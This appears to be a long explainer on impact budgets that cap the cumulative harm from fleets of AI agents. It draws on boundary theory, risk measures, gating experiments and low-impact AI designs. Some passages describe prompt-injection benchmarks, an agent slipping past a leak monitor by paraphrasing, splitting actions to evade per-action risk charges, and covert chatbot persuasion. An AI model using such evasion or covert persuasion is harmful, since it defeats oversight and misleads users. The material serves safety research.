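# Holding AI systems to cumulative impact budgets across instances and time

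## What is an impact budget, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An impact budget is a cap on the total harm, risk or change that an AI system, or a group of AI systems, may cause over a stated scope and period. Each action uses up part of the budget, called its charge, and a ledger records past charges and the remaining balance. The system may not take an action whose charge exceeds that balance, even if nobody would have objected to the action on its own. Credit-card limits and cloud-computing quotas already work this way for money and machine time. Impact budgets extend the method to harm, which has no natural unit and often no obvious account holder.

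Suppose a town archive has a staff of three. A television programme mentions a local family, and the next day 4,000 people ask their AI agents to find out more. Each agent sends the archive one email. The emails are polite, truthful and lawful, and they ask for the kind of information the archive exists to provide, so no agent has done anything wrong. But at ten minutes per reply, answering them all would take 667 hours, or about 32 working days for each of the three staff.

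Each of the 4,000 agents is an instance, meaning one running copy of an AI system, and many of them probably share a model. Each worked for one episode, a bounded run such as a task or a session. An instance's state normally resets after an episode, so an agent that wrote on Monday may have no record of it on Tuesday. None of the agents had any information about the others.

The usual safeguards don't prevent this. A side constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, forbids a kind of action no matter how much good it would do. Here, the agents may not lie to the archivist or break into the catalogue, and they did neither. A per-action gate allows or refuses each action without regard to what has already happened, so it allows all 4,000 emails.

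Something close to this has already happened, although people still did the sending. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track in Sydney whose lease came under threat. With help from AI, its supporters made 3,682 submissions to the city council, where the previous record for a development application was 800. The track's operator put the total at 45 days of staff reading and 345,000 words, an average of fewer than 100 words per submission.

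Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed a surge in requests to AI. Their method can't estimate how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges they chart did not begin close to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In almost all the cases, a language model writes the text and a person submits it by hand. They found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. The archive's bad day is therefore a short step beyond the documented cases.

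### Why a rule about boundaries misses the total

Boundary-based design is one careful attempt to say what a harmless AI would refrain from doing. It keeps an AI safe by stopping it from crossing the boundaries of other agents, such as their bodies, property or computer systems, without consent. The idea owes most to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) uses "boundary" to mean whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a digital firewall or a national border. Boundaries come with protocols for crossing them. For example, in a culture with a norm against touching people uninvited, someone who wants to hug his boss asks permission first.

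Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* formalizes this. It splits the world at each moment into an environment, the interior of one living system, and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, through which the environment acts on the system (its perceptions), and an active part, through which the system acts on the environment. Critch measures leaks in both directions. "Infiltration" is the information, aggregated over time, that gets from the environment into the interior or the active part without passing through the passive part. "Exfiltration" is the corresponding leak outward. The boundary is perfect when both are zero. A system may also choose to open its boundary, as when two single-celled organisms exchange DNA, and this does not count as a violation.

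The archive opened its public inbox to strangers, so emails arrive through the passive part of the boundary and add nothing to infiltration, even when there are four thousand of them.

Critch's definition also requires that a living system be able to keep itself going, which depends on its environment staying hospitable enough. A defender of boundaries could reply that the flood of email as a whole violates the archive's boundary if it makes that environment inhospitable. That seems right, but the rule still doesn't work as a rule for agents, because each sender added ten minutes. To pass the first email and refuse the last, a check would have to count what the other senders had already added, which means keeping a ledger.

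Tolerance for small crossings widens the gap. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, describes an electrician who overhears a customer's phone call and chimes in with a joke. The joke is strictly outside the job, but it's fine because boundaries are approximate. However, a tolerance that applies to each crossing separately sets no limit on their total. The same post suggests that "too much" impact will often mean violating the boundary of some existing living or life-supporting system. The archive is an exception, since it got too much from senders who each stayed inside the rules.

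The other main advocate is David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, put forward a "deontic sufficiency hypothesis": people can write down a set of features of possible futures, in terms they understand, such that keeping all of them near zero is feasible and makes existential safety very likely. He was optimistic largely because of the work on boundaries. (He has since called the draft largely outdated, and points readers to his later programme, Safeguarded AI.)

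Davidad doesn't think boundaries are enough. In a written dialogue from 2024, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that clean air and clean water would probably need specifications of their own. Small contributions from many sources collect in air and water, and neither lies inside any one agent's boundary. A reader's comment below the dialogue asks which toxins, and in what quantity, one person could feed another before it became a violation, giving examples that range from the carbon dioxide in a breath to a lot of alcohol. A rule about boundary crossings therefore has to specify an amount, and for anything that builds up, the amount that matters is the total. Davidad's scheme could include a total, because its features describe whole stretches of the future, but someone would still have to specify it.

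### Five choices

An impact budget is one way to limit the cumulative impact of AI systems. Any proposal for one has to specify which impacts count, whom they count against, the period covered, the cap, and what happens when the budget is used up.

For the archive, the budget should count the minutes staff will need to answer each email, because staff time is what the archive lacks. Somebody therefore has to estimate those minutes before the email goes out. Counting emails is the obvious alternative, but it's a poor choice because it ignores how complex each one is. Schmitz and colleagues separate surges in the number of requests from surges in the complexity of each request, and they note that rate limits are unlikely to help with complexity. In one German social court case, the submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic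 flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

The choice of account holder, or principal, matters at least as much. Suppose every user gets an hour of the archive's time per day. If each of the 4,000 users takes ten minutes, nobody comes near the limit, but the archive is still overwhelmed. Some governments have responded to floods of requests by limiting each claimant, which would fail here for the same reason. The principal has to be a party that is responsible for many of the senders, and the natural candidate is the company that runs the agents. Even a company may be too small a unit, because five companies that each keep to the cap can together send the archive five times that amount.

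The period can be one working day, because staff time renews daily. The cap could be 240 minutes, a bit under a fifth of the 21 hours that three people work in a day. The next email goes out only if *S* + *c* ≤ 240, where *S* is the sum of today's charges so far and *c* is the charge for that email. The twenty-fourth email is the last one that fits.

The company could refuse the twenty-fifth letter, which is simple, but its sender has as good a right to an answer as the first twenty-four. Making the letter wait is kinder, though at 24 a day the queue would take 167 working days to clear. The company could also merge the duplicates into one letter. Or it could ask the archive whether it wants any more letters, as in the old boundary protocol, but this time asking about the total.

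Two published proposals answer the same five questions differently. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) is about companies whose agents spend money, delete data and deploy code. Its motivating example is a fleet of fifty purchasing agents that each stay within their own limits but together far exceed their owner's limit. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) is about military agents and borrows from research on safe exploration, in which a learning system must limit the damage it does while it learns.

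| | Town archive | Mohammadi | Sahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Minutes of staff time | Loss that remains after compensation, recovery and revocation | Irreversibility score from 0 to 1 for each tool call |
| Principal | The company running the agents | The agent, its workflow and the customer that owns them, each with an account | The agent |
| Period | One working day | A renewable window: short to stop bursts, long to stop campaigns | One mission, unless a commander replenishes the budget |
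| Cap | 240 minutes | Set by a budget authority | Set by the operational commander |
| When spent | Wait, merge or ask | Refusal, or a separate and audited exception | A human must re-authorise |

Mohammadi also distinguishes a budget from ordinary access control, which determines whether an action is permissible. A budget blocks even a permissible action if that action would push the cumulative total over the limit.

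That sum is accurate only if the charges in it are. If each reply to the archive's visitors takes twenty minutes rather than the ten charged, the company's ledger will show 240 minutes on a day when the staff worked 480. Real harm or exposure above the cap is an overdraw, which can't be detected from the ledger alone. Mohammadi therefore separates two guarantees. The ledger can keep declared charges under the cap if the accounting works as designed. Whether actual losses stay under it depends on how accurately the charges reflect them.

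### Three ways a total can do harm

The right price depends on how the harm builds up, and the archive's trouble could take three forms.

Staff time is additive. The last email takes as long to answer as the first, so the ledger can record the harm of each email directly, and its total is the total harm.

Suppose instead that the archive keeps ten hours a week free for unexpected requests. The first sixty emails then do no noticeable harm. After that, the archive starts to miss legal deadlines, and if enough emails keep arriving, it closes to catch up. Harm of this kind appears only past a threshold, and the accumulated level at which it becomes severe or irreversible is called the danger threshold. A budget that counted only the harm each email does would not work here, because the first sixty would count for nothing and whoever sent the next one would be held responsible for everything.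 The budget has to count the load each email adds, even though each addition is harmless by itself, and the cap has to be below the danger threshold. Schmitz and colleagues observe that many public services already run close to capacity, so there may not be much room below it.

The last form is many small risks of one large harm. Suppose every email has an attachment with a one in 100,000 chance of crashing the archive's old software and wiping the catalogue. If 4,000 arrive in a day, the chance of losing the catalogue that day is about 4 percent. On most such days nothing happens, and the staff get no backlog and no warning, though the danger is real. The amount counted against the budget here has to be a probability, or a probability multiplied by a loss.

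A method that works well elsewhere can easily get this wrong. Mohammadi measures an action's impact by a high quantile of its possible losses. The simulations use the 95th percentile, which is the figure that the loss will stay at or below 95 times in 100. This is suitably cautious for a purchase that might not be refundable, but it gives zero for the attachment, which does no damage well over 95 times in 100. A ledger could add up 4,000 zeros and still show a full budget, much as the boundary rule did. Mohammadi doesn't insist on this measure, and mentions expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst cases, as a better-behaved alternative.

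If a budget adds up Sahoo's scores, two actions that score 0.5 use as much of it as one that scores 1. That is reasonable for harms that add up, but much less so near a threshold, where the second action may do nearly all the damage. Mohammadi thinks adding scores suits settings with few agents and human supervision, but breaks down in dense fleets. One flood can also do harm in all three ways at once. When losses are hard to measure in a common unit, Mohammadi allows the charge to be a list, with separate numbers for money, data loss, availability and legal exposure.

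### A meter outside or an aim inside

An impact budget can be enforced by software outside the AI. When the agent proposes an action, the software calculates how much of the budget it would use, checks how much is left, and allows or blocks it. Mohammadi's design works this way, and it keeps the calculation out of the agent's reach so that a compromised model can't decide how much its own actions count against the budget. The agent doesn't need any representation of the budget to do its work.

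The budget can also be part of the AI's objective. The designer might subtract a penalty for impact from the AI's reward, or train it to do as well as it can while keeping its expected total impact under the cap. Such an AI takes the budget into account when it chooses a plan, and no outside software needs to block its actions. Critch discusses a related choice in the case of the electrician, who has a goal (working wiring) and a scope (this house, these repairs, by these means). Critch thinks it is a mistake, though a tempting one, to combine the two into a single objective function.

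Real designs may mix the two. Sahoo's agent has to stop for a human when its budget runs out, as it would with any outside meter. But it also has to show its operator in advance which tool calls it plans to make and how much of the budget they will use, which requires it to forecast its own consumption.

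## How do small risks and small harms add up?

The 4 percent chance of losing the archive's catalogue comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that one action does harm, so that the chance it does none is 1 − *p*. If *n* such actions are independent, meaning that how one turns out has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them are harmless is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one harm is whatever remains:

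1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 4,000 attachments at one in 100,000 each, this gives a 3.9 percent chance of at least one harm. For a one-in-a-million risk taken a million times, the chance is about 63 percent. The average number of harms in a million such actions is exactly one, but some runs have two or more, which balance out the 37 percent that have none.

| Actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk | Chance of at least one harm | Sum of the risks |
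|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 300% |

The sum in the last column is easier to compute than the exact chance, and it is never too low. This follows from a rule called the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For example, suppose tomorrow could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. If one email wipes the catalogue in three of them and another email wipes it in two, the archive loses its catalogue in at most five. The number is smaller if both emails wipe the catalogue in the same version of tomorrow, because the sum counts that version twice. The bound holds whether or not the emails are independent.

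A ledger can therefore work by adding up the risk of each action. If the total stays under the cap, so does the chance of any harm, however the actions are related. Each entry must be the action's risk given everything that has happened so far. If yesterday's crash left the archive's software half repaired, today's attachment is more dangerous than yesterday's, and the ledger should record a higher risk for it. If an action starts another agent, the ledger must include that agent's risks too.

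### When every copy has the same fault

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each working for a different customer, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of wiping its customer's records. If the copies fail independently, at least one customer loses their records on 63 percent of days. On average, one customer a day loses their records, and the chance that more than five do in a day is about 0.06 percent.

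Now suppose the danger comes from a flaw in the model itself, which an unusual input triggers in every copy at once, on one day in 10,000. Each copy is as risky as before, and the average is still one customer a day, since 10,000 losses are spread over 10,000 days. But the chance of any loss on a given day drops from 63 percent to 0.01 percent, and when losses do occur, all 10,000 customers lose everything on the same day.

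The sum of the risks equals the expected number of harms no matter how the copies are related, so it is the same for both fleets. A budget on that sum therefore treats steady small losses the same as one enormous loss. If society can absorb one loss a day indefinitely but not 10,000 at once, the shared fault is far worse. For a harm that can happen only once, the shared fault is better. If 10,000 copies might all wipe the same catalogue on the same day, the daily risk to the catalogue is 0.01 percent when the copies share a fault and 63 percent when they are independent.

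A shared fault also makes a good safety record very weak evidence that a fleet is safe. The fleet with the flaw has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 days without a loss. An analyst who treated those 10 million harmless actions as independent trials would conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk per action is below about three in 10 million, when the true risk is more than 300 times higher.

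### A common measure of risk that doesn't add

Mohammadi's simulations deduct the 95th percentile of each action's possible losses from the budget. Banks use the same measure, called value at risk, and economists have known since the 1990s that adding up the values for separate risks can understate the combined risk.

In GlobalCapital's *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss*, the economist Kevin Dowd describes two independent investments, each with a 4 percent chance of losing £100 and a 96 percent chance of losing nothing. Each has a 95 percent value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing at least 95 percent of the time. When the two are held together, the chance that neither loses money is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 percent. The chance of at least one loss is therefore 7.84 percent, which is more than 5 percent, so the value at risk rises from zero for each investment to £100 for the pair.

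The property that fails here is subadditivity, which requires that the measured risk of a whole be no more than the sum of the measured risks of its parts. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) included it among four properties that they thought any sensible measure should have. Without it, as noted in the GlobalCapital column, a firm could lower the capital it must hold by breaking itself up. Similarly, the operator of a fleet of agents could bring every charge to zero by giving each agent a single risky action.

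Raising the confidence level doesn't fix this. Hofert and McNeil (2015), in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables*, studied portfolios of bonds that either pay or default. For a given portfolio, value at risk becomes subadditive at a high enough confidence level, but for any level, there is a portfolio for which it isn't subadditive. The archive's attachments, for example, would each still count for zero at 99.9 percent confidence.

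Dowd's example comes out differently with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases. In the worst 5 percent of cases for one investment, it loses £100 in 4 percentage points and nothing in the other 1, so the average loss is £80. In the worst 5 percent for the pair, both lose in 0.16 percentage points and one loses in the other 4.84, so the average is £103.20, less than the £160 from adding the two separately. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) proved that the sum is never less than the expected shortfall of the combination, whatever the losses look like. They had a practical worry much like the one about agents. Banks often found it too hard to compute value at risk for the whole firm, so they added up the figures for each desk, although the true figure could be much larger than the sum.

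Expected shortfall works well for the attachments. If the catalogue is worth £100,000, each attachment has an expected shortfall of £20, and the sum for 4,000 attachments is £80,000. The expected shortfall of the whole batch is about £78,400, so simple addition is nearly exact here.

If each customer's loss counts as one unit, the charges for the 10,000 copies add up to 20. That is exactly the expected shortfall of the fleet with the shared fault, but the independent fleet's is only about 3.5. Adding expected shortfalls therefore amounts to assuming that all the copies will fail together. That seems sensible for copies of one model, though it would block a lot of safe work if the copies were independent. Value at risk is wrongly higher for the independent fleet, at 3, than for the fleet in which every copy fails on the same day, where it is zero.

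### Safe steps and unsafe episodes

Some harms take several actions. For example, an agent might read a private certificate, copy a field from it into a note, and later email the note outside the organization. No single action looks like a leak unless somebody connects it to the others. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) designed a gate for harms like this in *G-CARB*, and much of their paper is about choosing what to count.

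Suppose an agent's episodes are 20 steps long, and in one episode out of five the last step leaks data. Even in the episodes with a leak, only 5 percent of the steps are harmful. A gate that has to keep the harmful share of steps at or below 5 percent would therefore never need to intervene, and a fifth of all episodes would still end in a leak. Adding harmless steps to each episode would lower the harmful share further without preventing any leaks.

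Yu and colleagues count episodes instead. Their ledger covers the stopped prefix, which is every action the agent carried out before the gate stopped it. The entry is 0 until a harmful event occurs, such as a privacy leak or a payment that serves an attacker. It then becomes 1 and stays at 1 even if the agent later repairs the damage.

Before each action, a simple scorer rates the danger from 0 to 1. The gate stops the episode at the first action that scores above a threshold λ, and hands over to a human or a sandbox. To choose λ, the developer takes *n* recorded episodes that ran without a gate and replays them at each possible threshold, counting the number *H*(λ) in which harm occurs before the stop. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

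(1 + *H*(λ)) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk budget. The extra 1 allows for the next episode, which nobody has seen yet, by assuming the worst about it. With 492 recorded episodes and a budget of 5 percent, the rule tolerates up to 23 harmful ones.

This guarantees that the chance of harm in a new episode is at most α on average. Actions within an episode can depend on each other in any way, but the episodes must be exchangeable, which roughly means that new ones come from the same source as the recorded ones and that their order makes no difference. A particular batch of episodes can still go over the budget, and the guarantee covers only harms that the ledger can detect.

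The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary task while an attacker may have planted instructions in the text its tools return. Yu and colleagues recorded 984 episodes from each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. They split each set in half at random 200 times, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. With no gate, harm occurred in 13.3 percent of episodes with Qwen2.5 and 22.5 percent with Qwen3.

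The first gate tested was calibrated on the share of harmful steps, with budgets of 5 and 10 percent. It kept that share below 5 percent every time, but harm still occurred in 13 to 23 percent of episodes, and in three of the four tests the result was the same as having no gate. When the gate was calibrated on the episode ledger instead, with a budget of 5 percent, harm occurred in only 3.5 percent of Qwen2.5 episodes and 4.1 percent of Qwen3 episodes.

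The "G" in G-CARB stands for graph. This version of the gate shows the scorer only the earlier records that connect to the proposed action, for example because both contain the same account number. This roughly halved the number of records shown, compared with the full history. With a 5 percent budget, it also let Qwen2.5 finish about 10 percentage points more of its tasks without help, though it made no difference for Qwen3.

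Picking the same number of earlier records at random did about as well as picking them with the graph. The scorer adds points for any private record in the evidence, even one with no connection to the proposed action, so shorter evidence of any kind lowers scores and reduces needless stops. The graph did help in an artificial test with 80 leaks and 240 harmless lookalikes. All the gates stopped every leak. The graph version stopped none of the lookalikes, while the full-history version stopped a third of them and the random version two thirds. In a companion test, the graph gate missed every leak once the researchers had removed both the record of where the data came from and its exact wording. An agent that paraphrases what it leaks might get past the gate.

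This safety sharply reduced how much the models could do unaided. With the random records and a 5 percent budget, the gate stopped 52 percent of Qwen2.5's episodes, and the model finished 17 percent of its tasks unaided, compared with 44 percent without the gate. The gate stopped 99 percent of Qwen3's episodes, which is nearly the same as switching the model off.

Blocking some innocent emails may be unavoidable. If a leak and an innocent email look identical to the gate, it has to treat them alike. Suppose a fifth of the emails are leaks and the budget for leaks is 5 percent of all emails. Then the gate can let through at most a quarter of all emails, and it has to block at least three quarters of the innocent ones. Yu and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any gate that can't tell the two apart, so the gate needs better evidence to block fewer innocent emails and stay within the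 budget.

G-CARB limits the risk per episode, so a fleet's total risk still grows with the number of episodes it runs. A company that ran a million episodes on a 5 percent budget could expect up to 50,000 harmful ones. Lowering the budget, α, helps only if there are enough recorded episodes. The left side of the rule can never be less than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of recorded episodes, so a budget of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them, with no harm before the stop in any.

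### One cautious choice, made many times

G-CARB's gate monitors the agent from outside. Quantilisers, an older idea, limit risk through how the agent chooses its actions. Jessica Taylor proposed them while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal.

A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the things people would do in the same situation and how often they would do them. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* = 0.1), and picks one of those at random. An agent that always took the best action it could find might choose something bizarre that happens to score well. The quantiliser rarely makes such a choice, because people rarely do bizarre things.

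The method discards 90 percent of the trusted distribution and scales up the rest tenfold, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the general rule that if the method keeps a fraction *q* of the distribution, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative. The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is.

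Agents make many choices, though. Suppose an agent makes *T* = 3 choices, with *q* = 0.1 each time. If each choice does its own separate harm, the same bound applies to the total. For example, if choices from the trusted distribution waste an average of one minute of staff time each, the quantiliser's choices waste an average of at most ten. Over three choices, that is at most 30 minutes instead of three, so the ratio is still at most 1/*q* = 10.

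Harms that depend on a combination of actions add up differently. Imagine an agent that looks after the archive's computers and can save money by closing an old backup, moving the catalogue to a cheaper disk, and keeping deleted files for a shorter time. Sensible people do each of these now and then, but somebody who does all three may lose the catalogue for good. Suppose that at each step the risky option makes up exactly the top tenth of the trusted distribution. A person choosing at random from that distribution would take all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The quantiliser takes all three every time, which makes the harm 1,000 times as likely, a factor of (1/*q*)ᵀ.

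Taylor knew about this problem, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The simplest way to keep the bound at 1/*q* is to assume that costs are independent across choices. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes a similar assumption in a version for long sequences of decisions. Her unknown cost is a sum of penalties over time, and each penalty depends only on the state of the world at that moment, not on how the world got there. This covers some combinations, such as all three backup measures being in place, but only if the description of the state is detailed enough to include them.

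The agent could also quantilise whole plans, picking from the best tenth of all three-step plans. Then no plan becomes more than ten times as likely, so the bound of 10 also covers combinations of steps. But the agent has to consider every sequence of steps in advance, which quickly becomes impractical.

A designer who wants to keep the choices separate and cap the total factor at 10 has to divide that factor among them. With three choices, *q* must be about 0.46 each time. With 100 choices, it must be about 0.977, so the agent discards only about the worst 2 percent of what people would do and does little more than imitate them. In logarithms, this is an impact budget of log 10, of which each choice uses log(1/*q*). Researchers add up privacy losses from repeated database queries in a similar way to limit the total.

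Even in the good case, the factor of 1/*q* only compares the quantiliser with the trusted distribution acting equally often. Somebody who writes to an archive twice a year may be a good model for one email, but nobody has seen that person write a million. The bound also fails if hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions do unseen good and the other half do equal unseen harm, so the average is zero. A quantiliser might prefer the harmful half, but multiplying the average by 1/*q* still gives zero, so the bound doesn't account for this harm. Carey proves that quantilisation guarantees nothing when the unseen effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

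Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games with misleading scores. They did better than agents that maximized the score. A quantiliser did much better than plain imitation in only one game, which involved a hopping robot, and only with *q* = 0.01. In the other two games, quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation.

### Small effects that may not build up

Cumulative budgets assume that small harms add up, but some may hardly do so. Political persuasion is a good test, because a chatbot that nudges its users' political views slightly in every conversation seems like the kind of problem a cumulative limit is meant to address.

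*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

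A ledger that counted every persuasive message equally would be badly wrong about their total effect, since one frank argument had about ten times the effect of two months of hints. It's less clear why the hints had so little effect. The chatbot argued only when the topic came up, so it may have had few chances, and a user who talks about politics every day might be affected more.

Fading could also be part of the explanation. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose that 40 percent of any effect survives each month. Then a push of the same size every month would never build up to more than about 1.7 times one push, however long it went on. (One follow-up after a month can't show that the fading continues at that rate,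 and the part that remains may be durable.)

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models now out-argue expert humans in studies, but finds no evidence that this has carried over to the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest this is because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger.

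However, an effect that doesn't build up within one person can still add up across many. If a chatbot with 100 million users shifted their opinions by the same 1 percentage point, a million more people would give the answer its responses favored. That may be enough to decide a close vote, but an account that tracked each user separately would show almost nothing.

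## How do low-impact AI designs measure and limit impact over time?

The calculations so far started from a known impact, such as ten minutes of an archivist's time or a one in 100,000 chance of losing a catalogue. But nobody can list in advance everything that an AI doing many kinds of work might damage. Since about 2015, some AI safety researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of impact that an AI could use to keep its impact low on any task.

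A measure of impact needs a baseline, which is the course of events against which the AI's effects are compared. It also has to ignore many effects, because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently partly for that reason, and swings a very close election. They think this should count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They care about the change that someone could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was running.

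The measure needs a unit too, and a bad one can make things worse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a high enough penalty just makes the AI shut down the plant.

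### A world without the AI

The AI in Armstrong and Levinstein's design maximizes

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is its impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. The task score has an upper limit and the impact doesn't, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing its task enormously well. If *u* runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the AI will never choose a plan with *R* above 1/*μ*. The penalty therefore contains a cap.

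The baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a nonzero probability, the signal that starts the AI could pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. In one version of the impact measure, *R*, the designers pick millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that the signal makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that was taking over the world could hardly avoid affecting some of these variables.

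This baseline accounts for accumulated impact well when there is only one AI. It covers everything the AI does after it is turned on, so the AI gains nothing by splitting one big change into a thousand small ones. It works badly with many AIs. When one of the 4,000 agents is about to write to the town archive, the baseline includes the other 3,999 whether or not this one is turned on. One more email hardly changes the probability of anything, so *R* is close to zero for every agent, even though their combined emails overwhelm the archive.

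Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one does. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, though they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems remain.

An earlier example in the same paper casts doubt on the patch. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice to work out the laser's *x*-coordinate and Bob to work out the *y*-coordinate. Alice considers only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the *y*-coordinate and the laser misses, so Alice can give the *x*-coordinate without much effect. Bob considers only worlds in which Alice is off, and so supplies the *y*-coordinate.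 In fact both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. It works only because the two small impacts don't add up to the large one and because each AI is indifferent to the other. The patch relies on that same indifference to prevent large joint impacts.

The patch may still do some good, because an AI that ignores worlds in which the other AIs are running has no reason to leave them half of a dangerous plan. Harmful combinations would then arise only by accident or because a person designed them, as with the laser.

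But agents can cause a flood of email without any motive to do so. If each of the 4,000 agents considers only worlds in which the others are off, each counts only one new email in the archive, and sends it. Indifference makes every agent ignore the worlds in which the harm happens. It also works poorly when agents can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if Alice and Bob were robots that could meet, each would have to explain away the other's presence, and their behaviour would probably become undefined. An agent that got an automatic reply about a backlog of 3,000 emails would have much the same problem.

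A designer could instead compare the actual world with one in which no agent in the fleet was ever turned on. The flood would then count as impact, but someone would still have to divide the total among the agents.

### A budget for changes in what an agent can do

The best-developed design with an explicit budget is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner (2018) proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Under AUP, an action has a large impact if it greatly changes how well the agent could achieve many different goals, including goals it doesn't have. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves nearly every other goal as achievable as before, unlike turning the planet into paperclips.

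Gains in ability count as much as losses because an agent that becomes better at achieving almost any goal has gained power, which Turner wanted to penalize. He also used the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for people's, which are much harder to estimate.

For each goal, the agent estimates the best score it could get if it took the proposed action and the best it could get if it did nothing. The penalty is a weighted average of the sizes of these differences, so gains count the same as losses. In theory the average covers every goal that a computer could evaluate, but in practice the designer picks a few.

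Suppose an agent that maintains the archive's computers could free disk space by deleting an old backup, and the designer has chosen four equally weighted goals.

| Goal | Best score if the agent does nothing | Best score after deleting the backup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the catalogue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Recover last year's records | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Store new scans | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
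| Send email | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average change is 0.2, which means little without a comparison. Turner therefore uses the penalty for a reference action, such as signalling a device to make one paperclip, as the unit of impact. The agent re-estimates this unit at every step and uses the smallest non-zero value so far. If the reference action has a penalty of 0.02, deleting the backup has an impact of ten units.

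The designer then sets a budget of *N* units. The value of a plan is

task score − (sum of penalties) / (*N* × unit)

The task score is never above 1, so a plan with an impact of more than *N* units always has a negative value, and the agent does nothing instead. With *N* = 20, the penalty for deleting the backup is 0.5. If the deletion raises the task score from 0 to 0.8, the plan has a value of 0.3 and the agent goes ahead.

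Suppose the agent could also compress the scans, which would use another six units and raise the task score to 1. Both actions together are worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, less than the 0.3 the agent gets without compressing, so it stops with ten units unused. The budget in AUP therefore also sets a penalty. Each unit used lowers the agent's score by a twentieth of the best possible score, even when plenty remain, whereas Mohammadi's ledger blocks nothing until the budget is nearly used up.

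An agent that only looked ahead could still exceed its impact budget. Turner gives the example of a button that carries a penalty of 0.1 per press and that the agent expects to add 0.5 to its task score. The agent would never plan more than five presses. But if every press failed, it would keep pressing, because its plans would not include the failed presses. He fixes this by subtracting past penalties from the score of every plan except the plan to do nothing.

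Because the penalties are absolute changes, the total can never fall. If the agent restores the deleted backup from a tape, this adds another ten units to the total, since it changes the same abilities back. Splitting an action into smaller steps doesn't reduce the total either. If the agent lowers the score for recovering records from 0.8 to 0.2 in six steps, the changes add up to at least 0.6. For a single agent, AUP's penalty is therefore subadditive, unlike value at risk.

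### Ways around the budget

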